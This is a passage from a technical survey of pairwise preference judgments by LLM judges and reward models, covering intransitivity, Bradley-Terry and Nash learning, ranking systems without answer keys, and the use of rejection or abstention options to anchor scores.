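Two other studies report very different rates, mainly because they count different things. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, treated a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. They looked for groups in which a chain of wins and ties leads from every answer to every other. If A beats B while C ties with both, all three belong to such a group, even though they form no strict cycle. A long chain can also bring many answers into one group. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, also counted changed verdicts as ties but separated strict cycles from other violations. They tested six judges on two sets of 200 texts, one of school reading passages and one of student essays.

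| Study | Judge | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Instructions with intransitive preferences among three systems | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | The same | 20.9–22.9% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Answers that belong to an intransitive group | 68.0% |
| Brocai and Becker | Six judges | Sets of three texts that form a strict cycle | 0.0% |
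| Brocai and Becker | Six judges | Sets of three with a violation involving ties | 3.6–29.3% |

Most of the violations that involve ties are compatible with a single score. Typically, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This happens, for example, when the texts score 2, 1.3 and 0.6 and differences of less than 1 count as ties.

A judge's verdicts can become more consistent without becoming much better. Yu and colleagues removed the verdicts responsible for intransitive groups from a judge's training data, which cut the data by about a fifth. The share of answers in such groups fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but agreement with human judges improved by only 0.6 points.

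### Do inconsistent verdicts matter?

Brocai and Becker argue that people worry too much about inconsistency, because it occurs mostly where it does little harm. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict between two items with a score gap of Δ changes the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the data, by exactly |Δ|. At a gap of 0.1 the change is tiny, since the model gives both verdicts nearly equal probability, and such reversals average out over many comparisons. A reversal at a gap of 3 is strong evidence of a mistake and does more damage to the ranking.

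In a simulation, several judges agreed with people at the same overall rate, 60%, but their disagreements were spread differently. The more a judge's disagreements fell on pairs that were far apart, the worse its ranking became. Gemma 3 4B, an extreme case among the real judges, picked the same text in both orders for only 22% of pairs of reading passages, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet its ranking correlated with the teachers' ranking at 0.68, almost the same as GPT-5.4 nano's 0.69.

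Across all six judges and both sets of texts, consistency on far-apart pairs correlated strongly with ranking accuracy, at 0.90. Intransitivity's correlation with accuracy was −0.61 and not statistically significant, but 12 data points are too few to rule out a moderate link. The argument also assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so it covers accidental cycles better than real ones.

It applies even less well to correctness. Two solutions may be identical except for one wrong digit, and a judge who overlooks the digit will give them nearly equal scores. They then rank as a close pair, so reversing the verdict counts as a negligible error even though only one solution is correct. Brocai and Becker expect the effect to matter less for mathematics or code when there is an objective standard and the candidates are well separated.

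### Near-copies in human votes

Human votes on Chatbot Arena provide indirect evidence about cycles. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 systems. They fitted a model that gives each system several numbers and can therefore represent cycles. It predicted held-out votes almost no better than the Bradley-Terry model, and it did worse on pairs of systems that were absent from its training data. Cycles between whole systems therefore seem to have little effect on these votes. Cycles between answers to the same prompt could still be common, since pooling votes over many prompts would hide them.

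The Bradley-Terry model does fail in a different way on this data. It underestimates how decisively people choose between closely related systems. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decided votes against its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B, while the results of both against other systems implied 60.3%. To measure the effect, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied each gap by a number k that depends on how the two systems are related:

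$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)}=k\,(s_A-s_B)$$

They set k to 1 for unrelated systems. Their estimates of k were 1.37 for two versions of the same system, 1.26 for two sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other systems from the same company. A value of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% into 57% and a predicted 70% into 76%. The estimate for two versions of the same system depends on how one handles ties. It is 1.37 without them, 1.21 in Davidson's model and 1.19 if a tie counts as half a win for each side. A set of newer votes gave similar results but was too small to confirm each of the three effects separately.

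One explanation comes from Thurstone's model of noisy judgment. If two systems write alike, much of the noise is common to both answers and cancels when the judge compares them. If the noise in the two answers has correlation ρ, the spread of the perceived difference is proportional to √(1 − ρ). If noise is uncorrelated between unrelated systems, k is 1/√(1 − ρ), so a k of 1.37 corresponds to a ρ of 0.47.

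Since k is always positive, the system with the higher score remains the favourite in every pair and only the odds change, so this effect does not create a cycle. Correcting for it moved no system by more than three places on the leaderboard, and no two related systems swapped places.

Near-copies matter for reward models because training pairs often consist of two answers from the same language model. Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesize that the same effect occurs in these pairs. In one set of human comparisons of summaries, they found a k of 1.17 for such pairs, but the effect wasn't clear in the training portion alone.

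A decisive vote, like any large gap in scores, need not reflect correctness. Readers may choose between two nearly identical answers as decisively when they differ only in layout as when one contains an error. In the Arena votes, similarity in wording and formatting predicted decisive choices better than similarity in meaning did.

The researchers also tested the earlier prediction about the reworded copy of 398, that a near-copy takes votes from every other answer in proportion. Four LLM judges chose among three answers, two of them from related systems. The near-copy took more of its votes from the related answer than an unrelated answer of similar strength did. The shift in log-odds was 0.10, whereas an exact duplicate that took votes only from its original would give 0.69. Within single prompts, the average shift was 0.03 and could have been zero.

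### Nash learning

One way to handle preferences that a single score can't represent is to do without the score. In Nash learning from human feedback, Munos and colleagues train a preference model that takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the chance that a person would prefer the first. Because it makes a separate estimate for each pair, it can predict 0.8 for all three pairs in the cycle.

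A language model then needs a different goal, since there is no score to maximise. Munos and colleagues look for the language model π that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

This is a game between two players who each choose how often to give each answer. When both play the solution, neither can gain by changing, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. In the cycle with chances of 0.8, a model that always gives answer A loses 80% of the time to one that always gives C. A model that gives each answer a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent:

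$$\tfrac13(0.5+0.2+0.8)=0.5$$

Training searches for the equilibrium by comparing each answer the language model writes with one from an opponent. In the main version, the opponent is a blend of the current language model and the one that training started from. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the chance that the language model's answer beats the opponent's.

The Nash solution differs most clearly from RLHF when opinion is almost evenly divided. In the example with three groups, suppose one group has 30% of the people and the other two have 35% each. The Bradley-Terry scores then differ slightly, and RLHF without its penalty would always give the highest-scoring answer. If the first group grew from 30% to just over a third, RLHF would switch completely to another answer. The Nash solution gives two of the answers 35% of the time each and the third 30%, and these shares change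 gradually with the size of the groups.

This variety is useful when people ask for opinions. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that the Nash solution gives more than one answer exactly when no answer beats all the others by a majority, and they recommend it as a way to preserve minority preferences. But variety can be harmful on a question of fact. Suppose that three wrong answers form the cycle above and that 60% of judges prefer each of them to the right answer. The Nash solution then gives each wrong answer a third of the time and never gives the right one.

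### The General Preference Model

A preference model that reads answers in pairs is slow to use with many answers. Comparing 100 answers with each other takes 4,950 pairs, even if one ignores their order. The General Preference Model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids this by reading each answer once and giving it a short list of numbers. In the simplest version, each answer has two numbers, a and b, and the log-odds that answer 1 beats answer 2 are

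$$s(1,2)=a_1b_2-b_1a_2$$

Swapping the answers changes the sign of the expression, so the two chances always add up to 1. If b is 1 for every answer, the expression becomes a₁ − a₂, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

The model can represent a cycle because two numbers define a direction as well as a size. If A, B and C are on a circle of radius 1, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, the expression equals the sine of the angle from the first answer in a pair to the second. This is 0.87 from A to B, B to C and C back to A, so each answer beats the next with probability 0.70. The model also learns a multiplier for each prompt, and a multiplier of 1.6 raises all three probabilities to 0.8. With more pairs of numbers per answer, the model can represent any pattern of preferences among a fixed set of answers.

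Zhang and colleagues tested this on cycles built from UltraFeedback, whose answers have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so the Bradley-Terry model could not have exceeded about 67%. The cycles were artificial, and the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs.

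On ordinary preference data, the advantage was smaller and less consistent. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the General Preference Model scored 91.9% on RewardBench, compared with 90.6% for Bradley-Terry. It did better on chat but slightly worse on reasoning (95.4% against 96.5%). With a 2-billion-parameter model, it led by 7.4 points overall and also did better on reasoning. RewardBench tests separate pairs, so these gains don't show that the data contain cycles.

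Training a language model with these preferences had mixed results. After three rounds with the 2-billion-parameter preference model and the paper's training method, the language model won 48.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 44.2% with Bradley-Terry. But its answers were 20% longer, and after a correction for length it won 37.7%, compared with 42.2% with Bradley-Terry.

### A right answer above a circle of wrong ones

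Suppose three wrong answers form a cycle and judges prefer the right answer to all of them. The simplest General Preference Model can't represent this. It places answers on a circle, where each answer beats only those less than 180° ahead of it, and no half-circle contains points at 0°, 120° and 240°. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that using more numbers per answer helps, but that however many the model uses, it can't represent an answer that beats every member of some longer cycle.

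Their solution is to add a Bradley-Terry score to the cyclic part:

$$s(1,2)=(r_1-r_2)+s_{\text{cyclic}}(1,2)$$

The cyclic part is bounded, so a large enough r ranks the right answer above all three wrong ones and leaves their cycle intact. In a test on artificial data of this kind, the combined model learned faster and more accurately than the General Preference Model.

The gain on *RewardBench 2*, where a model has to pick out correct answers, was small. The combined 8-billion-parameter model averaged 70.95%, compared with 70.10% for Bradley-Terry and 70.08% for the General Preference Model. On mathematics, Bradley-Terry scored highest of the three, with 64.5% against 60.1% for the combined model. On Ties, the combined model's lead of 0.98 points equals one question out of 102.

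The combined model can place a right answer above a cycle of wrong answers only if judges prefer it to them. The added score r also has the same free constant c(x) as any Bradley-Terry score.

The cyclic part has no fixed standard either. Under the General Preference Model, every answer has log-odds of 0 against itself, whether it is right or wrong. In the training method that Zhang and colleagues propose, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's reward is its average log-odds against the whole group. For every pair, one answer gains what the other loses, so the rewards in a group add up to zero. Even if every answer in the group is wrong, some usually get a positive reward.

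Representing preferences more faithfully can even lead to more wrong answers. In the earlier drug-dose example, suppose 80% of judges prefer the neat wrong reply to the plain correct one. A general preference model can learn that 80% exactly, whatever the judges think of other replies. If these are the only two replies, the Nash solution without a penalty is to give the wrong dose every time.

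## Do many comparisons add up to a measure of correctness?

Comparisons pooled over many questions can rank systems by accuracy fairly well, even when the judge has no answer key and could answer few of the questions itself, but they do not show how accurate any system is. The ranking also depends on what sways the judge when both answers are right or both are wrong, and such pairs are often the majority.

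### Ranking systems without an answer key

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested comparisons on questions with known answers. They used five benchmarks: GSM8K, SimpleQA (short factual questions), MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many fields), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). They removed any multiple-choice options, so each system had to write its own answer. Between 10 and 27 systems took each benchmark. An LLM judge, which was not given the correct answer, then read two answers to the same question and picked the one it was more confident was correct.

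The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model to between 5,000 and 115,000 verdicts per benchmark. They compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge, tau averaged 0.79, so about one pair of systems in ten was in the wrong order. Tau was between 0.82 and 0.88 on four benchmarks and 0.56 on SimpleQA. gpt-oss-20b answers only 4.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly, fewer than nearly every system it was judging, but it still put about four fifths of the pairs in the right order.

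The test was slightly easier than a real leaderboard, because Remeli and Hardt had removed systems until any two differed by at least one percentage point in accuracy. On GSM8K, restoring the close competitors raised the number of systems from 27 to 41 but lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82. The Bradley-Terry formula made little difference, since ranking systems by the share of comparisons they won still gave an average tau of 0.77.

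### Why the order survives

A short calculation, not taken from Remeli and Hardt's paper, shows how a judge can rank systems on questions it mostly can't answer. Suppose system A is right with probability *a* and system B is right with probability *b*, independently. When exactly one answer is right (a discriminative pair), the judge picks it with probability *q*. When both are right or both are wrong (a non-discriminative pair), each system wins half the time.

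| Who is right | Share of pairs | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | a(1 − b) | q |
| Only B | (1 − a)b | 1 − q |
| Both or neither | ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) | ½ |

Multiplying each share by A's chance of winning and adding up gives

$$P(A \text{ wins})=\tfrac12+\left(q-\tfrac12\right)\bigl[a(1-b)-(1-a)b\bigr]=\tfrac12+\left(q-\tfrac12\right)(a-b)$$

If *q* is above one half, the more accurate system wins more than half of its comparisons. Real systems tend to fail on the same questions, but this doesn't change the result. The share of pairs that only A gets right always exceeds the share that only B gets right by *a* − *b*, whether or not the mistakes are independent. (Independence does affect how many pairs are discriminative.)

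Many comparisons by a poor judge can still produce a good ranking, because a weaker judge shrinks the margin without reversing it. Suppose that A is right 90% of the time and B 80%. If the judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time when only one is correct (*q* = 0.9), A wins 54% of comparisons. If *q* is 0.55, A wins 50.5%. A win rate of 54% is two standard errors above 50% after about 625 comparisons on separate questions, while a win rate of 50.5% needs about 40,000.

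However, the comparisons still don't determine how accurate A and B are, just as they didn't when the judge could declare ties. If A were right 20% of the time and B 10%, A would again win 54% of comparisons with a *q* of 0.9. In both examples, 74% of the pairs are non-discriminative. Nearly all of these pairs have two right answers in the first example and two wrong answers in the second.

The calculation also accounts for another of Remeli and Hardt's findings, that Bradley-Terry scores rose roughly in a straight line with accuracy. (The linear correlation averaged 0.88 with gpt-oss-20b as the judge.) Near one half, the log-odds of winning are about four times the distance from one half, so

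$$s_A-s_B\approx 4\left(q-\tfrac12\right)(a-b)$$

But the zero point and slope of this line are unknown. A score gap of 0.16 corresponds to 10 percentage points of accuracy if *q* is 0.9 and to 40 points if *q* is 0.6. Remeli and Hardt acknowledge that when every system fails at a task, their ranking "does not detect collective incompetence".

A similar problem arises even when every contest has a known right outcome. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of conversations in which one conversation contains a single planted flaw, and asked 21 LLM judges to identify the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. They then treated each attempt as a match between a judge and a pair, and ranked the judges with the Bradley-Terry model. A pair that all the judges get right, or all get wrong, has no effect on the judges' order, so they dropped 118 of the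 821 pairs. But measuring how good the judges are would require counting those pairs, and using the answer key to tell which ones every judge got right and which ones every judge got wrong.

### When the order flips

The calculation assumed that the systems split the non-discriminative pairs evenly. Let *N* be the share of such pairs and *r* the share of them that A wins. Then

$$P(A \text{ wins})=\tfrac12+\left(q-\tfrac12\right)(a-b)+\left(r-\tfrac12\right)N$$

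If A is 90% accurate, B is 80% accurate, and *q* is 0.9, A gets 17 percentage points of its win rate from discriminative pairs. If A wins only 44% of the other pairs, it gets another 32.6 points, for a total of 49.6%, and B ranks higher despite being less accurate. A mild preference for B's layout would be enough to cause this. More comparisons would only make the wrong order look more certain.

The risk of ranking the less accurate system first grows as the two systems get closer in accuracy. If A is 95% accurate and B is 94% accurate, their answers are both right or both wrong in about 90% of pairs, and A falls behind if it wins 49.5% of those pairs.

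The judge must also recognise both systems' right answers about equally well. Suppose again that A is right 90% of the time and B 80%, but that B explains its right answers more convincingly. If the judge picks the right answer in 95% of the pairs where only B is right but only 70% of those where only A is right, each system wins exactly half of all comparisons.

In Remeli and Hardt's data, about 58% of pairs were non-discriminative, meaning that both answers were right or both were wrong. (Elsewhere the paper puts discriminative pairs at 26% to 37% of the total, which leaves some pairs in neither group.) A ranking based only on the non-discriminative pairs had a tau of 0.68 with the accuracy ranking, compared with 0.80 for all pairs, so the more accurate system usually won these pairs. If the systems had split them evenly, the ranking would have been unrelated to accuracy.

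Part of the reason was a defect that the researchers call echo. Some systems keep writing after their final answer, repeating a phrase or inventing further questions and answering them. An automatic check flagged echo in 65% of answers to BIG-Bench Hard. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Echo was more common in wrong answers, and judges disliked it.

To test whether echo itself changed the verdicts, Remeli and Hardt had OpenAI's o3 model compare the answers in 500 pairs without echo. It chose the answer labelled A in 65% of pairs. That share fell to 29% when they added three repetitions of the question and answer to the end of A, and rose to 81% when they added them to B instead. On 108 discriminative pairs, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. But o3 was a strong judge, and a judge that can't recognise the right answer may well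 be swayed by repetition on those pairs too.

Here the judge's dislike of repetition improved the ranking, because the less accurate systems also repeated themselves. A developer could remove the repetition from a weaker system without making its answers more accurate, and that system would then win more comparisons. Remeli and Hardt found that correcting their rankings for answer length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family made little difference. They did not test systems that developers had deliberately trained to win comparisons.

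Keeping only discriminative pairs improved the ranking where there were enough of them. The share of system pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. But selecting discriminative pairs requires knowing which answers are right.

### Comparing and grading with a weak judge

The obvious alternative is to have the same judge grade each answer as correct or incorrect and then rank systems by how many of their answers pass. Remeli and Hardt tried this with all five of their judges. The table shows tau for SimpleQA and the average over the five benchmarks:

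| Judge | Judge's own accuracy on SimpleQA | SimpleQA, comparing | SimpleQA, grading | Average, comparing | Average, grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

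On SimpleQA, comparing beat grading for three of the four weak judges. For gpt-oss-20b, comparing did better on average only because of this benchmark, since grading gave a slightly better ranking on the other four. Phi-4 provides the strongest evidence for comparing. Its grades were nearly useless for ranking systems on MMLU-Pro, with a tau of −0.09, but its comparisons of answers to the same questions gave a tau of 0.91.

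Refusals partly explain phi-4's failure on SimpleQA. The accuracy ranking there counted only questions that a system attempted, but phi-4 marked 77% of unattempted questions as incorrect, which pushed down cautious systems such as the Claude models. The comparisons avoided this problem because Remeli and Hardt had left out pairs with an unattempted answer, so the two methods were not tested on quite the same task.

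A poor grader can still rank systems well, for much the same reason that a poor comparer can. If a grader passes right answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*, regardless of which system wrote them, then two systems that are right at rates *a* and *b* have pass rates that differ by (*t* − *f*)(*a* − *b*). The order is therefore right as long as *t* exceeds *f*, however lenient the grader is. Gemma passed 91.3% of attempted answers on SimpleQA, where the best system was right only about half the time, and its grades still gave a tau of 0.67.

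Equal leniency toward all systems doesn't fully explain Gemma's result. The three least accurate systems gave roughly twice as many wrong answers as the three most accurate, but Gemma rejected 7.6% to 21.6% of the weak systems' answers and 1.2% to 2.2% of the strong systems' answers. Gemma seems to have been better at spotting the weak systems' mistakes. Remeli and Hardt treat this as luck, and a judge that was better at spotting strong systems' mistakes would have done worse.

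Rare, serious errors also affect grades and comparisons differently. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that a few serious errors can make a strong system rank too low on average scores, while comparisons still identify it as strong. That is an advantage if the errors are flukes of the scoring. But a system that recommends a fatal dose in one answer out of a hundred loses at most one comparison in a hundred because of it, and it could lose just as many for a clumsy sentence.

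### When people compare more accurately than they estimate

The belief that comparing is easier than grading has experimental support. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. For each task, 100 workers were split at random between two versions. In one they estimated a number for each item, and in the other they chose which of two items had the larger number. The researchers turned the estimates into comparisons by checking which of two successive estimates was larger. Five of the tasks had true answers:

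| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when estimating | Median time, comparing | Median time, estimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Misspelled words in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

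Comparing was faster and more accurate than estimating on all five tasks. If people compared two items by estimating each one and checking which number was larger, their direct comparisons should have been no more accurate than comparisons derived from their estimates. They must be using another method, such as looking at the two circles side by side. The advantage was small for spelling, the task most like checking an answer for mistakes.

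A single comparison is also less informative than an estimate, because it has only two possible outcomes. Shah and colleagues therefore calculated how accurately each method recovers the underlying numbers from *n* judgements, using Thurstone's model for the comparisons. For both methods, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so more judgements do not in themselves favour either one. Comparing is better if its noise is low enough relative to the noise in estimates. The bounds are too wide to give a usable cut-off, and Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

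They also combined the judgements of five workers at a time on three of the tasks. For distances between cities, the squared error was 0.330 with estimates and 0.168 with comparisons. For spelling, estimates did slightly better, at 0.350 against 0.358, though comparisons still gave the better order on all three tasks. Before measuring these errors, the researchers rescaled both the true numbers and the recovered ones to run from −1 to 1, so the results concern relative positions. A method could score perfectly without showing whether the worst paragraph had 5 misspelled words or 50.

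### Ties in the grades of LLM judges

LLM judges often give two answers the same grade even when they can tell them apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade answers to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades and gave both answers the same grade in about two thirds of pairs responding to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-graded of four answers produced only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have.

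Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 had given equal grades to answers whose reference scores differed. Its direct comparisons agreed with the reference scores on 78.5% of those pairs, ranging from 66.3% where the scores were close to 94.1% where they were far apart. The grades had hidden differences that GPT-5 could detect. But the reference scores are quality ratings supplied with the dataset, so the 78.5% measures how often GPT-5 chose the better answer, which was not necessarily correct.

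Comparing lost its advantage over grading in a stricter test of best-of-4, in which the judge compared all six pairs of answers to each prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini, comparing achieved 12.3% of the possible improvement and grading achieved 26.2%. With GPT-5, the figures were 68.6% and 79.8%. Comparing also used at least twice as much text. The samples were small (100 and 40 prompts), but the results are reason enough not to assume that comparing is always more precise. Averaging several grades can also break ties. In a sample of 500 prompts, averaging five grades per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, and the judge picked the best answer slightly more often.

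When a judge rates two answers almost equally, its choice between them may also be close to random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two LLM judges graded pairs of answers on a 10-point scale, and the grades within a pair differed on average by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Both judges still picked winners when they had to choose, but on many questions with almost equal grades, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

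Grades also contain information about which prompts received good answers overall, which comparisons leave out. This information corresponds to the constant c(x) in Bradley-Terry scores. In Landesberg's main dataset, GPT-5's grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all answers, but only 0.27 after he removed the differences between prompts. Much of the grades' accuracy therefore came from those differences.

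### A borrowed threshold

A threshold can appear to come from the comparisons when the researchers set it themselves. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini assess 232 submissions to a machine-learning conference from their titles and abstracts. In one method, the model rated each paper from 1 to 10. In another, it compared papers in pairs, and the researchers used the results to compute Elo ratings, which are updated after each comparison using a version of the Bradley-Terry formula. Both methods ordered the papers about equally well; their rank correlations with the human reviewers' scores were 0.42 and 0.41.

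When Huang and Zhou set an acceptance threshold of 6, the direct ratings rejected 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, and the Elo ratings rejected 66.4%. The direct ratings were too generous, with 97% of them between 6 and 8. But Elo ratings have no natural position on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers had rescaled them so that the lowest-rated paper received a 1 and the highest-rated a 10, which would happen even if all 232 papers were very poor.

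Huang and Zhou then repeated the experiment with all 11,513 scored submissions and set each method's cut-off to reject 59.5% of papers, the share that human reviewers had scored below 6. This time the direct ratings agreed with the reviewers slightly better than the Elo ratings did. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.112 for the direct ratings and 0.079 for the Elo ratings. The direct ratings also used about a quarter as many calls to the model. The 59.5% figure came from the reviewers' scores, and neither the direct ratings nor the comparisons had provided it.

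## What extra judgement would supply the missing standard?

Letting judges also choose "reject both" sets the zero point for scores that pairwise comparisons leave undefined, so an answer's score shows whether judges would accept it. Acceptance is closer to correctness than preference is, but it is not the same thing. Measuring correctness itself requires a person or a program to check answers against a standard, and the available methods differ mainly in who does the checking and what it costs.

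### An option to reject every answer

Economists who study consumer choice often include an outside option, such as buying nothing. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) applies the idea to language models. A judge sees several answers to a prompt and either picks one or rejects them all.

Let s_i be the score of answer i, and let C be the value of rejection, meaning how good an answer must be before the judge prefers it to nothing. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the judge perceives each value with Gumbel noise and picks the highest. The chance of picking answer i is then

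$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{C}+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by e^C fixes the value of rejection at zero. With r_i = s_i − C, this gives

$$P(\text{pick } i)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{r_j}},\qquad P(\text{reject all})=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

and dividing the first chance by the second gives

$$r_i=\log\frac{P(\text{pick } i)}{P(\text{reject all})}$$

Because rejection's score is fixed at zero, an answer's score is the log-odds of choosing it over rejection. When it is the only answer offered, a score above 0 means that more than half of the judges would accept it. Adding the same constant to every answer's score now changes the predictions, because rejection's score stays at zero.

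In the earlier multiplication example, two right replies to 17 times 24 and two wrong replies to 23 times 19 both split the judges 73 to 27, so the comparisons looked the same. Suppose that the judges may now reject both replies:

| Question | Reply with working | Number alone | Reject both | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 times 24 (both right) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 2 and 1 |
| 23 times 19 (both wrong) | 24% | 9% | 67% | −1 and −2 |

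The judges who pick a reply still split 73 to 27 on both questions, but the questions differ in how often judges reject both replies. Deleting the rejections, as Wang and colleagues did with the both-bad verdicts in HelpSteer2-Preference, leaves ordinary Bradley-Terry data. Deleting only half of them would raise every score by log 2, or 0.69, and move some unacceptable answers above zero. Rho and Lee therefore warn developers not to rebalance the data when rejections are very common or very rare.

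The value of rejection can differ between prompts. Rho and Lee expect judges to hold an answer to a factual question to a higher standard than a piece of creative writing. Their model estimates only the difference between an answer's quality and the standard for its prompt, so a poem and an answer about a drug dose can both score 1 without being equally good.

The model also predicts that judges reject less often when they see more answers, even if all the answers are equally bad. They would reject 73% of the time when shown a single answer with a score of −1, but only 21% of the time when shown ten such answers. That may be realistic for ten different poems, but it is hardly realistic for ten copies of the answer 41. Rho and Lee call the underlying assumption of independent noise a tolerable approximation and accept that similar answers would need a richer model.

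### A test on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested the method on Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model from Google, which they first trained to write positive film reviews. They then had it continue the openings of real reviews, twice each. In place of the judge, they used a sentiment classifier that scored each continuation from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). They set rejection at 0, added random noise, and recorded the option with the highest total. With this noise, even a fully positive continuation would lose to rejection 27% of the time. They trained a reward model on 10,000 of these choices and tested it on 1,000 new prompts.

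With best-of-N, the average quality of the chosen review rose as N grew, but false acceptances, in which the reward model scored an unacceptable review above 0, also rose, from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32. More samples give the reward model more chances to overrate a bad answer. Suppose every answer to a hard prompt is bad and the reward model scores 5% of them above 0. A single answer then passes 5% of the time, but the best of 32 passes 81% of the time, since 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81.

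The remedy is to raise the threshold as N grows. Let F(r) be the share of answers to hard prompts that score r or less. Rho and Lee choose the threshold τ_N so that

$$F(\tau_N)^N=F(0)$$

In the example, the threshold for 32 samples lets through only 0.16% of bad answers, so the chance that the best of 32 passes is 5% again. In the experiment, the thresholds rose from 0.26 for 4 samples to 0.75 for 32.

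The final system wrote 16 reviews and stopped if the best one passed the threshold for 16. Otherwise it wrote 16 more and applied the threshold for 32. False acceptances fell from 210 to 63, and the mean reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. However, the system also turned down many more acceptable reviews. The share of acceptable reviews that it accepted fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. (The outcomes in the paper's table add up to 2,000 for each method, although the text gives 1,000 test prompts, so the percentages are safer to use than the counts.)

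The baseline used the same reward model with a threshold of 0, so the improvement came from the stricter thresholds. Rho and Lee did not compare their reward model with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with its own threshold. They also counted a prompt as hard only if the reward model scored fewer than 5% of the answers above 0, so a prompt whose answers the model consistently overrated would not count as hard.

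The larger limitation is that the experiment tests acceptability rather than correctness. A film review can be positive or negative, but it has no right continuation. On a factual question, the outside option records only what judges would accept. Judges who can't multiply may accept the wrong answer 398, which would then score above 0. The simulated judge's standard also stayed fixed, while a real judge's might change.

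### Pairs that include an abstention

Developers can get a similar anchor without a third choice by making "I am not sure" one of the two answers. When only one answer is offered, the outside-option formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with rejection as the other option. Suppose "I am not sure" has a score of 0 on every prompt. If 80 of 100 judges prefer it to 398, then 398 scores log(20/80), or −1.39. A comparison of 398 with 41 can't determine this score, because both scores could rise or fall by the same amount without changing the predicted preference.

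The anchor is only as clear as the value that judges place on an abstention. Let a right answer be worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −w. An answer that has a chance *p* of being right is worth p − w(1 − p) on average, so it beats an abstention when

$$p>\frac{w}{1+w}$$

*TIAR* (2026) points out that a training scheme with w = 1 sets this cut-off at 0.5 for every question. If w is 9, the cut-off is 0.9. One judge might use 0.5 for film trivia and another might use 0.9 for drug doses, and the recorded preference would look the same.

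Stating the cut-off may not be enough when a language model has to apply it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although the stated threshold was 10%. It also cites work in which a model trained with the option to abstain ended up always abstaining.

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on comparisons that include abstentions. They used 100 expert-written questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage. Four language models answered every question in six settings. The supporting passage was among the ten supplied in three settings and missing in the other three. An LLM judge labelled each of the 2,400 answers as an attempt or an abstention, and marked whether each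 attempt was correct, complete and supported by the passages.

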